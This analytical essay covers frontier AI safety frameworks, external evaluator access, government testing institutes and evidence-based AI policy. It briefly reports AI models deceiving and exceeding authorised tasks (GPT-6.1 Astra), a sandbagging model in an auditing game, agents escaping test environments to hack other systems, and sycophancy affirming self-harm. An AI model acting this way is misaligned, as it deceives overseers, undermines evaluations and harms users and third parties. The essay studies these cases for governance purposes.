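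On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It said that it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models. (METR, which had seen internal data, had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.)

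With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was unsure about a model it had already built, whereas in November it acted on a forecast. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, which is useful if the danger is events moving too fast. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check because they have no finished model to test.

OpenAI's framework from April 2025 has a similar threshold, but the details are quite different.

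| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the pace of progress | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | Five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months |
| Other way to reach it | Models can replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | A research agent better than human scientists |
| Main response | Security research, closer monitoring, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

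A company whose progress had tripled would be over Anthropic's threshold and well under OpenAI's. Anthropic would therefore act earlier, but it promises a milder response, with no commitment to stop at the threshold. It has promised to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and to aim for stricter precautions if it is confident that its competitors are taking them too.

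### A model that OpenAI held back because of its behaviour

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

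OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier despite its Critical level of cyber ability. The obstacle to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra was its propensity, or how it tended to behave. A company that looked only at capability scores might have released it with the safeguards already built for GPT-6 Astra.

Capability findings affect how strict alignment tests need to be, because once a model can break into well-protected systems, even a small tendency to exceed its instructions becomes dangerous. In August, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout the training of its most capable models. It also introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it.

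OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes its methods as fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers actively try to provoke bad behaviour. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI says it now thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. OpenAI concedes that an equally rigorous case would be hard to make for AI, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

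### How firm are the promises?

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

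| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including monitoring capabilities against thresholds | 21% | 54% |
| Governing decisions | 20% | 75% |

The low scores for analysis are partly due to the state of the science, since even the best practices combined earn only 39%. That explanation doesn't apply to governance, where companies could adopt familiar arrangements such as internal audits, but seven of the twelve scored zero on those.

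Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This is a serious problem for the "cannot rule out" rule, because nobody can say whether an allowance of 20 points is large enough without knowing how small a chance of disaster the company is aiming for. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, so their frameworks offer little protection against an ability that no one thought to test.

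The promised responses can also be vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would want from its safeguards against misuse.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could score badly and still behave carefully, or the reverse. Many of the scores also required subjective judgements. The scores cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

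One of the two main reasons companies give for keeping their promises flexible is that they don't know enough to be specific. Anthropic says that it can't yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which precautions will be adequate. The events of 2026 support this reason for tests, because a company that had tied its decisions to a 2025 cyber test would have found that its models soon passed nearly every task. Lack of knowledge is a weaker reason for leaving open who can stop a release or what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

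The other reason is competition. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research.

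OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a narrower exception that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry when companies measure their risk against each other's.

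Outside observers disagreed about Anthropic's change. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about the company's constraints to commitments it would not keep in practice. GovAI welcomed the new risk reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. These views are compatible, because the new policy may describe more accurately what Anthropic will do even though people who relied on the old one were misled about how firm it was.

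Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. It publishes every version with a record of the changes, so outsiders can see when Anthropic weakens a promise. But they have less opportunity to object before a revision takes effect, because Anthropic can publish it the same day.

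## Who gets to test the models, when, and with what access?

A developer's claim that a model is below a threshold, or that its safeguards are strong enough, rests mainly on tests the developer ran itself. Most frontier models run on the developer's own computers, so outsiders can check the claim only with the access the developer gives them. An ordinary customer can question the released model but can't switch off its safeguards, train it freely, read the developer's test records, or try the model before release.

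These limits rule out much of what worked in earlier experiments. Fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities that no prompt could recover, and AISI learned how well the Astra models could attack Zero Energy by testing them with their safeguards off. An outsider without such access may give a model a low score and be unable to tell how much the test missed.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

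| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | What they can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Send prompts, read the answers and the written reasoning, switch off filters, use a version that rarely refuses | The model's standing instructions and tools, broad topics in its training data, how its safeguards work, brief statements about the company's own tests | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
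| 2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune it on their own data, see the probability of each possible next word, see how the filters respond | How the company ran its tests, and the model's detailed settings | Abilities that prompting misses, and more precise success rates |
| 3, "white-box" | Read and alter its internal activity, train it towards any goal, examine the filters directly | Full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, the design of the scaffold | Some hidden behaviours, and whether the company's evidence supports its claims |

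Even at level 1, the version that rarely refuses makes a large difference, because refusals can hide what a model knows, as they did with gpt-oss. The written reasoning also helps evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of ability. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of.

Seeing probabilities, at level 2, can save a great many runs. Suppose a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who only reads answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it in 1,000 tries, while one who can see the probabilities can read off the 0.1% after a single query. For longer answers, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the successive words:

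P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each word of a 500-word answer a probability of 99%, it will write exactly that answer about 0.7% of the time. This is a lower limit on its success rate, because other wordings may also be correct.

The advantage of level 3 over level 2 may be smaller than it sounds. In AISI's auditing game, the blue team caught the sandbagger Cedar only once it could train the models, which suggests that fine-tuning can matter more than a view of the network's internals. Charnock and colleagues expect level 3 to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes mainly from open models. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

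Outside testers can be told very little about a company's own tests. In 2025 OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings on one model did not contradict the company's internal results. This assurance was somewhat useful, but METR could not use it to judge whether OpenAI had tested the model well. Full transcripts might show, for instance, that a model scored low because its scaffold kept crashing.

Time limits what evaluators can do with their access. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly have to rely on existing tests and basic prompting, and can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. With more time, evaluators can do both, but the company may have to delay its release. The model may also change during testing, so that evaluators end up testing a different version from the one the company releases, as AISI did with its early copy of Mythos Preview.

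Deeper access carries security risks. Evaluators who see probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design, and criminals could use a leaked method for getting round its filters. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, or having them work on site. Charnock and colleagues therefore think that companies could already offer level 2, though they did not measure what this would cost.

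### AISI has to be invited

AISI is a research body inside the British government, not a regulator. It has built a large technical staff despite paying less than AI companies do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. However, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on the goodwill of the companies, which joined the 2023 testing statement voluntarily. Parliament would have to pass a law to change this.

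AISI's access came into doubt in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly's article on that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House made the request because it wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

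This reason makes some sense for a model that can find unknown software flaws, since a government that gets it first can repair its own systems first. It doesn't explain why an ally's testers would have to wait when others did not. METR, an American non-profit, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the day the model came out. If the reports are right, METR had early access to a model that the British government's testers may not have seen.

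The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), neither the administration nor the companies had yet commented on the report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer.

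AISI could still test the public versions during those days, as any customer could, but such tests start too late to influence the release, and the safeguards remain on. AISI evidently regained more than a customer's access, because it later tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without safeguards.

The companies had reasons to comply with a request from the government. In June, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of announcing them, after President Trump issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the government then allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, and that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

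The same month, Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but a company that has just seen the government block a rival's product may not feel free to refuse.

### What the institutes share

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known as the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. It works with developers under voluntary agreements, tests models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and evaluates foreign models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic have let both CAISI and AISI examine several versions of their safety filters, and have shared how the filters worked and their known weaknesses, so that the institutes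 could look for further flaws.

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. They cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which recommended in its guidance on automated tests holding some tasks back for the final score. AISI also publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one.

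Shared software lets institutes repeat one another's tests and compare the results, but it doesn't give them access to the models. An institute that has Inspect but no agreement with OpenAI can test only what OpenAI sells. Even AISI, which has more experience than most institutes, apparently lost its early access because of one government's request.

### What the law can compel

The European Union can demand access to models. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to a model through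 its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also fine a provider for refusing that access. The Commission can evaluate a model only when it is investigating a serious risk or has found that the provider's documents are not enough to tell whether the provider is complying, so it can't routinely check every release.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way of showing that they comply. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories have to:

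- try to bring out a model's full ability, so that they don't underestimate it or miss sandbagging
- test whether safeguards work, including against people trying to get round them
- give evaluators the model's specification, standing instructions, training data and earlier test results, where the risk and the method call for them
- allow at least 20 working days for most evaluations
- give outside evaluators who monitor a model after release access to the versions with the fewest safeguards

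The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. A company can meet its requirements through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their levels 1, 2 and 3. They read the code as requiring signatories to provide at least level 1, including a version of the model with few safeguards. They infer this last requirement, since the code explicitly calls for such versions only after release, and they argue that providing them before release would carry about the same risk and cost. They concede that others could read the code differently, and that following best practice may not always be enough to comply.

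Companies were not meeting the time requirement in 2025. Outside evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each roughly a quarter of the time deemed appropriate in the code. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 working days with a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, and the state gets no right to test the model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate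 authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check it. The law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But officials can verify only some of the evidence from a summary, and the report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

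### Models in use before release

Most outside testing happens shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model for weeks or months. In that time, staff may have let it write code, run experiments or control other systems, and thieves could have stolen it. For this reason, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate basis for managing risk. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was not on sale, so a test just before release would have come too late.

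Earlier testing would address this, but companies keep training a model until shortly before they release it, so an early result may not apply to the final version. Evaluators therefore probably need to test a model more than once, starting before the company's staff use it widely. This would take more staff time for both the evaluators and the company than a single test before release.

How EU law applies to testing before a model's release is in dispute. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the law.

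The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. If an agent attacks a real company's servers during a test, regulators could argue that the conditions had become real. The companies could reply that they meant to run a closed simulation and that an accident doesn't change what kind of test it was. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development, but because the code is voluntary, it can't extend the reach of the Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Those investigations may lead to an answer.

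SB 53 is clearer about internal use. Large developers have to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February, though, capabilities can change a lot in three months.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

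A small METR team got an unusually close look at models in internal use when it spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, the team got much more information than outsiders usually do, with less freedom to run its own tests.

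METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without that help.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to the messier parts of research. News reports can easily leave out these caveats. AP (2026), for instance, reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

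People who could see only released models might have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the internal models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

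METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

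The wording matters because Anthropic had set its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

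### The evidence METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

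The redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem, because outsiders can't rely on METR's reading as safely as they could if the evidence pointed clearly one way. Other experts need to see the evidence too when experts could reasonably disagree about it.

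Earlier reviews lost less information to redaction, though METR saw less of some companies' data. Lucas Sato said that the redactions to METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had no effect on its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the review's conclusions. Training data and forecasts contain more that a company would want to hide from competitors than a document written for reviewers does, so deeper access may often mean more redaction.

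Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

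The concern about accelerating others is reasonable here, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing the methods that sped up one company could add to it. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to a particular deletion.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies is premature because auditors need settled methods and claims precise enough to be proved false, and the study of how AI might escape human control has neither. Developing safety standards therefore requires evidence that other researchers can examine and dispute. This argument is strong for publishing test methods and results,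 but weaker for publishing training recipes, which others could copy.

Some of the evidence could go to public authorities without going to competitors, and Congress, unlike METR, would not need Anthropic's permission to see it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

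## Must capabilities be fully understood before risks can be managed?

Deeper access would let outsiders learn more about frontier models, but not everything. Whether that matters depends on how much knowledge good risk management needs. The strong claim is that nobody can manage a model's risks soundly without full knowledge of its capabilities, and the weak claim is that knowing more about them helps. The governments at Bletchley mostly relied on the weak claim, although Sunak came close to the strong one when he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood.

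Anyone who accepts the strong claim has to delay either the rules or the models until the models' capabilities are fully understood. Under the weak claim alone, people can act now and keep paying for tests as long as the results are likely to improve later decisions.

### Full knowledge is out of reach

The strong claim requires a full understanding of capabilities, which nobody can achieve. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarises what AI safety researchers broadly agree on. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper states that the worst behaviour evaluators find in a model is usually only a lower bound on the worst it could do. Established methods can't give high confidence about the worst case, and current tests generally can't rule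 out a given harmful capability.

In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how strongly GPT-4o tended to agree with its users. The model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Engineers can put numerical limits on how often a jet engine or nuclear reactor will fail. Bengio and colleagues hope research will lead to similar assurances for AI, but say nobody can give strong ones for current frontier models.

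A supporter of the strong claim could accept all this and conclude that developers should stop. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, come close to this position. They don't ask developers to know everything about a model. Instead, they want regulators to require a list of the assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The developer would have to justify each assumption, and outside experts would review the justifications. For a model that already exists, there are three main assumptions:

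- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the stand-in tasks can't do the dangerous task by some other route.
- The evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability.

These assumptions are easy to get wrong. A model that can't find software flaws might still get into a company's network by talking an employee into giving up a password, so testing only for flaw-finding would not show that the network is safe. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, partly because evaluators can have more access to the model than the public does. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that no human has noticed.

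Predicting the next model's abilities from today's tests requires a separate set of seven assumptions, including that a milder ability will always appear before the dangerous one and that evaluators will have enough time between the two to notice.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if tests reveal too much danger or if the developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability, which is demanding. A developer that was 90% sure of each of the three assumptions, for independent reasons, would be only 73% sure of all three.

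The proposal would stop developers from presenting a low score as proof of safety. It matters less when a developer already acknowledges that its model has a dangerous ability and relies on safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Regulators could still ask what assumptions those safeguards depend on and why the developer thinks the model has no other dangerous ability.

But people would also be halting development without full knowledge. Anyone who thinks a halt can be a sound response to ignorance has given up the strong claim, because they accept at least one way of managing the risk without knowing everything. The weak claim still holds, because every assumption a developer can justify leaves it with fewer dangers to guard against.

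### The evidence dilemma

Collecting evidence takes time, and the harm may come first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

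More testing before release would only partly solve this, because a model's results in those tests don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. The same writers call this the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, training language models to sound warm and empathetic made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Some evidence therefore appears only once people are using a model, so a government that waits for it before acting leaves people exposed to the risks it wanted to avoid.

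An example with invented numbers shows how either mistake can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, it will cause $20 million of damage, spread evenly over the next year, unless the developer takes a precaution. The precaution costs $1 million a year and prevents all the damage. A test that will determine whether the model has the ability takes six months.

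| What the developer does | Expected cost if the chance is 10% | Expected cost if the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no precaution | $2.00 million | $0.40 million |
| Takes the precaution all year | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Waits for the test, then acts on the result | $1.05 million | $0.21 million |
| Takes the precaution now and drops it if the test finds nothing | $0.55 million | $0.51 million |
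| Knows the answer from the start | $0.10 million | $0.02 million |

Knowing the answer from the start has by far the lowest cost in both columns, as expected under the weak claim. But a developer without that knowledge can still choose well. It should take the precaution now and review it later if the chance is 10%, and wait if the chance is 2%. The two policies cost the same at 5%, so the developer only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that, which doesn't require a complete account of the model.

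The example assumes the developer can drop the precaution as soon as the test finds nothing. If a law makes the precaution permanent, acting now costs the full $1 million, which is hardly better than waiting even when the chance is 10%. The risk of entrenching a bad measure is therefore an important part of the dilemma.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of serious harm from AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in a 2024 book that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it isn't a reason to wait, because a government that waits is also assuming that the chance of serious harm in the meantime is low.

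A record without disasters is weak evidence for that bet. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine flights without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate as high as 28% per flight, according to the formula that evaluators can use for a series of failed tests.

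### Rules that produce evidence

Several politicians and researchers have argued that governments should have strong evidence before they regulate AI. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy.

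Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

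Companies may not produce evidence of AI risks on their own. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so outside researchers could not learn from its mistakes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If governments refuse to act without evidence, companies that want to avoid regulation have another reason not to record any.

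Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that they think governments could adopt without settling which risks are real. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, have outsiders assess the risks, describe their security, and document whether they have a way to shut a model down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of the measures in full and five in part. The UK had hosted the Bletchley summit but had adopted only one measure, a testing institute.

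Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is plausible because registration mostly means paperwork. Independent risk assessments are more of a burden because they take staff time and can delay a release. The paper points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do risk assessments, but that is less reassuring for a new company with fewer staff.

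Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. This history shows that such calls can serve an industry's interests, but not that the people making them about AI are wrong or insincere, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating those people as a single group. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because Bommasani's group set its high standard only for highly committal policy, and most of the 15 measures commit a government to very little.

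*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats technical predictions and historical experience as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. One of its examples is the early internet, where technical choices persisted even as new risks emerged. This is a reason to build in safety early, before changes become expensive.

The evidence dilemma therefore counts against the strong claim, because insisting on full knowledge means always waiting, even when waiting is more dangerous than acting. It does not count against the weak claim, and process rules are a way to put that claim into practice.

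### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The release goes ahead if a regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, but is delayed if the company has to prove that it is safe. Participants in the scientists' roundtable at Bletchley wanted the burden to stay with the companies that sell AI. According to the UK government's summary, they thought that the scientific community should design the tests used to demonstrate safety to policymakers.

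There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the companies. They have the best access to the models and can pay for the tests. They also profit from a release, while much of the harm from a bad one would fall on other people. Requiring companies to prove a model is safe before they sell it also gives them a reason to look for problems. They have a reason not to look if they can sell it until somebody proves it is dangerous.

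Placing the burden of proof on companies works only with a suitable standard of proof. If regulators demanded certainty that a model has no dangerous ability, no company could meet the standard and the rule would amount to a permanent ban on new models. If they accepted any plausible argument, the burden would make little difference.

One way to set the standard is to follow the example of drug approval. Bengio and colleagues compare tests of AI systems in real settings with clinical trials, which can start with small, controlled groups and expand gradually to uncover side effects. Under such a system, a company needs only enough evidence to justify the next step, which then produces evidence for the one after. Expanding gradually also limits how many people a mistake can hurt.

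The comparison with drugs has limits. Unlike a drug, a model can gain new capabilities when somebody writes better software for it. Nobody can recall an open model after its first public release, so that release is effectively the last stage, and the standard of proof before it would need to be higher.

### The same ability can do very different amounts of harm

Suppose two hospitals run software with the same flaw, and a criminal uses a model to break into both. One hospital keeps offline backups and is working again the next day. The other has none and turns patients away for a month. The model's ability was the same in both cases, so even an evaluator who had measured it perfectly could not have predicted the damage without knowing about the hospitals.

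Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on making every model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of those defences.

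Good test results can also mislead people about a system's benefits. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The tool was a much narrower system than a frontier model, which people use in far more settings than a developer could reproduce in tests.

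Participants in a Bletchley roundtable chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University wanted evaluations to account for the settings in which people use AI. They said the tests should be continuous and cover whole workflows instead of fixed sets of questions. They also wanted governments to make better use of their existing tools and clarify how existing rules, such as those on privacy and liability, apply to AI. A court can hold a company responsible for a harmful product without first establishing everything the product can do.

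These arguments also refute the strong claim that capabilities must be fully understood before risks can be managed. Even full knowledge of a model's capabilities would not be enough to manage its risks, and people can reduce those risks considerably by changing things other than the model.

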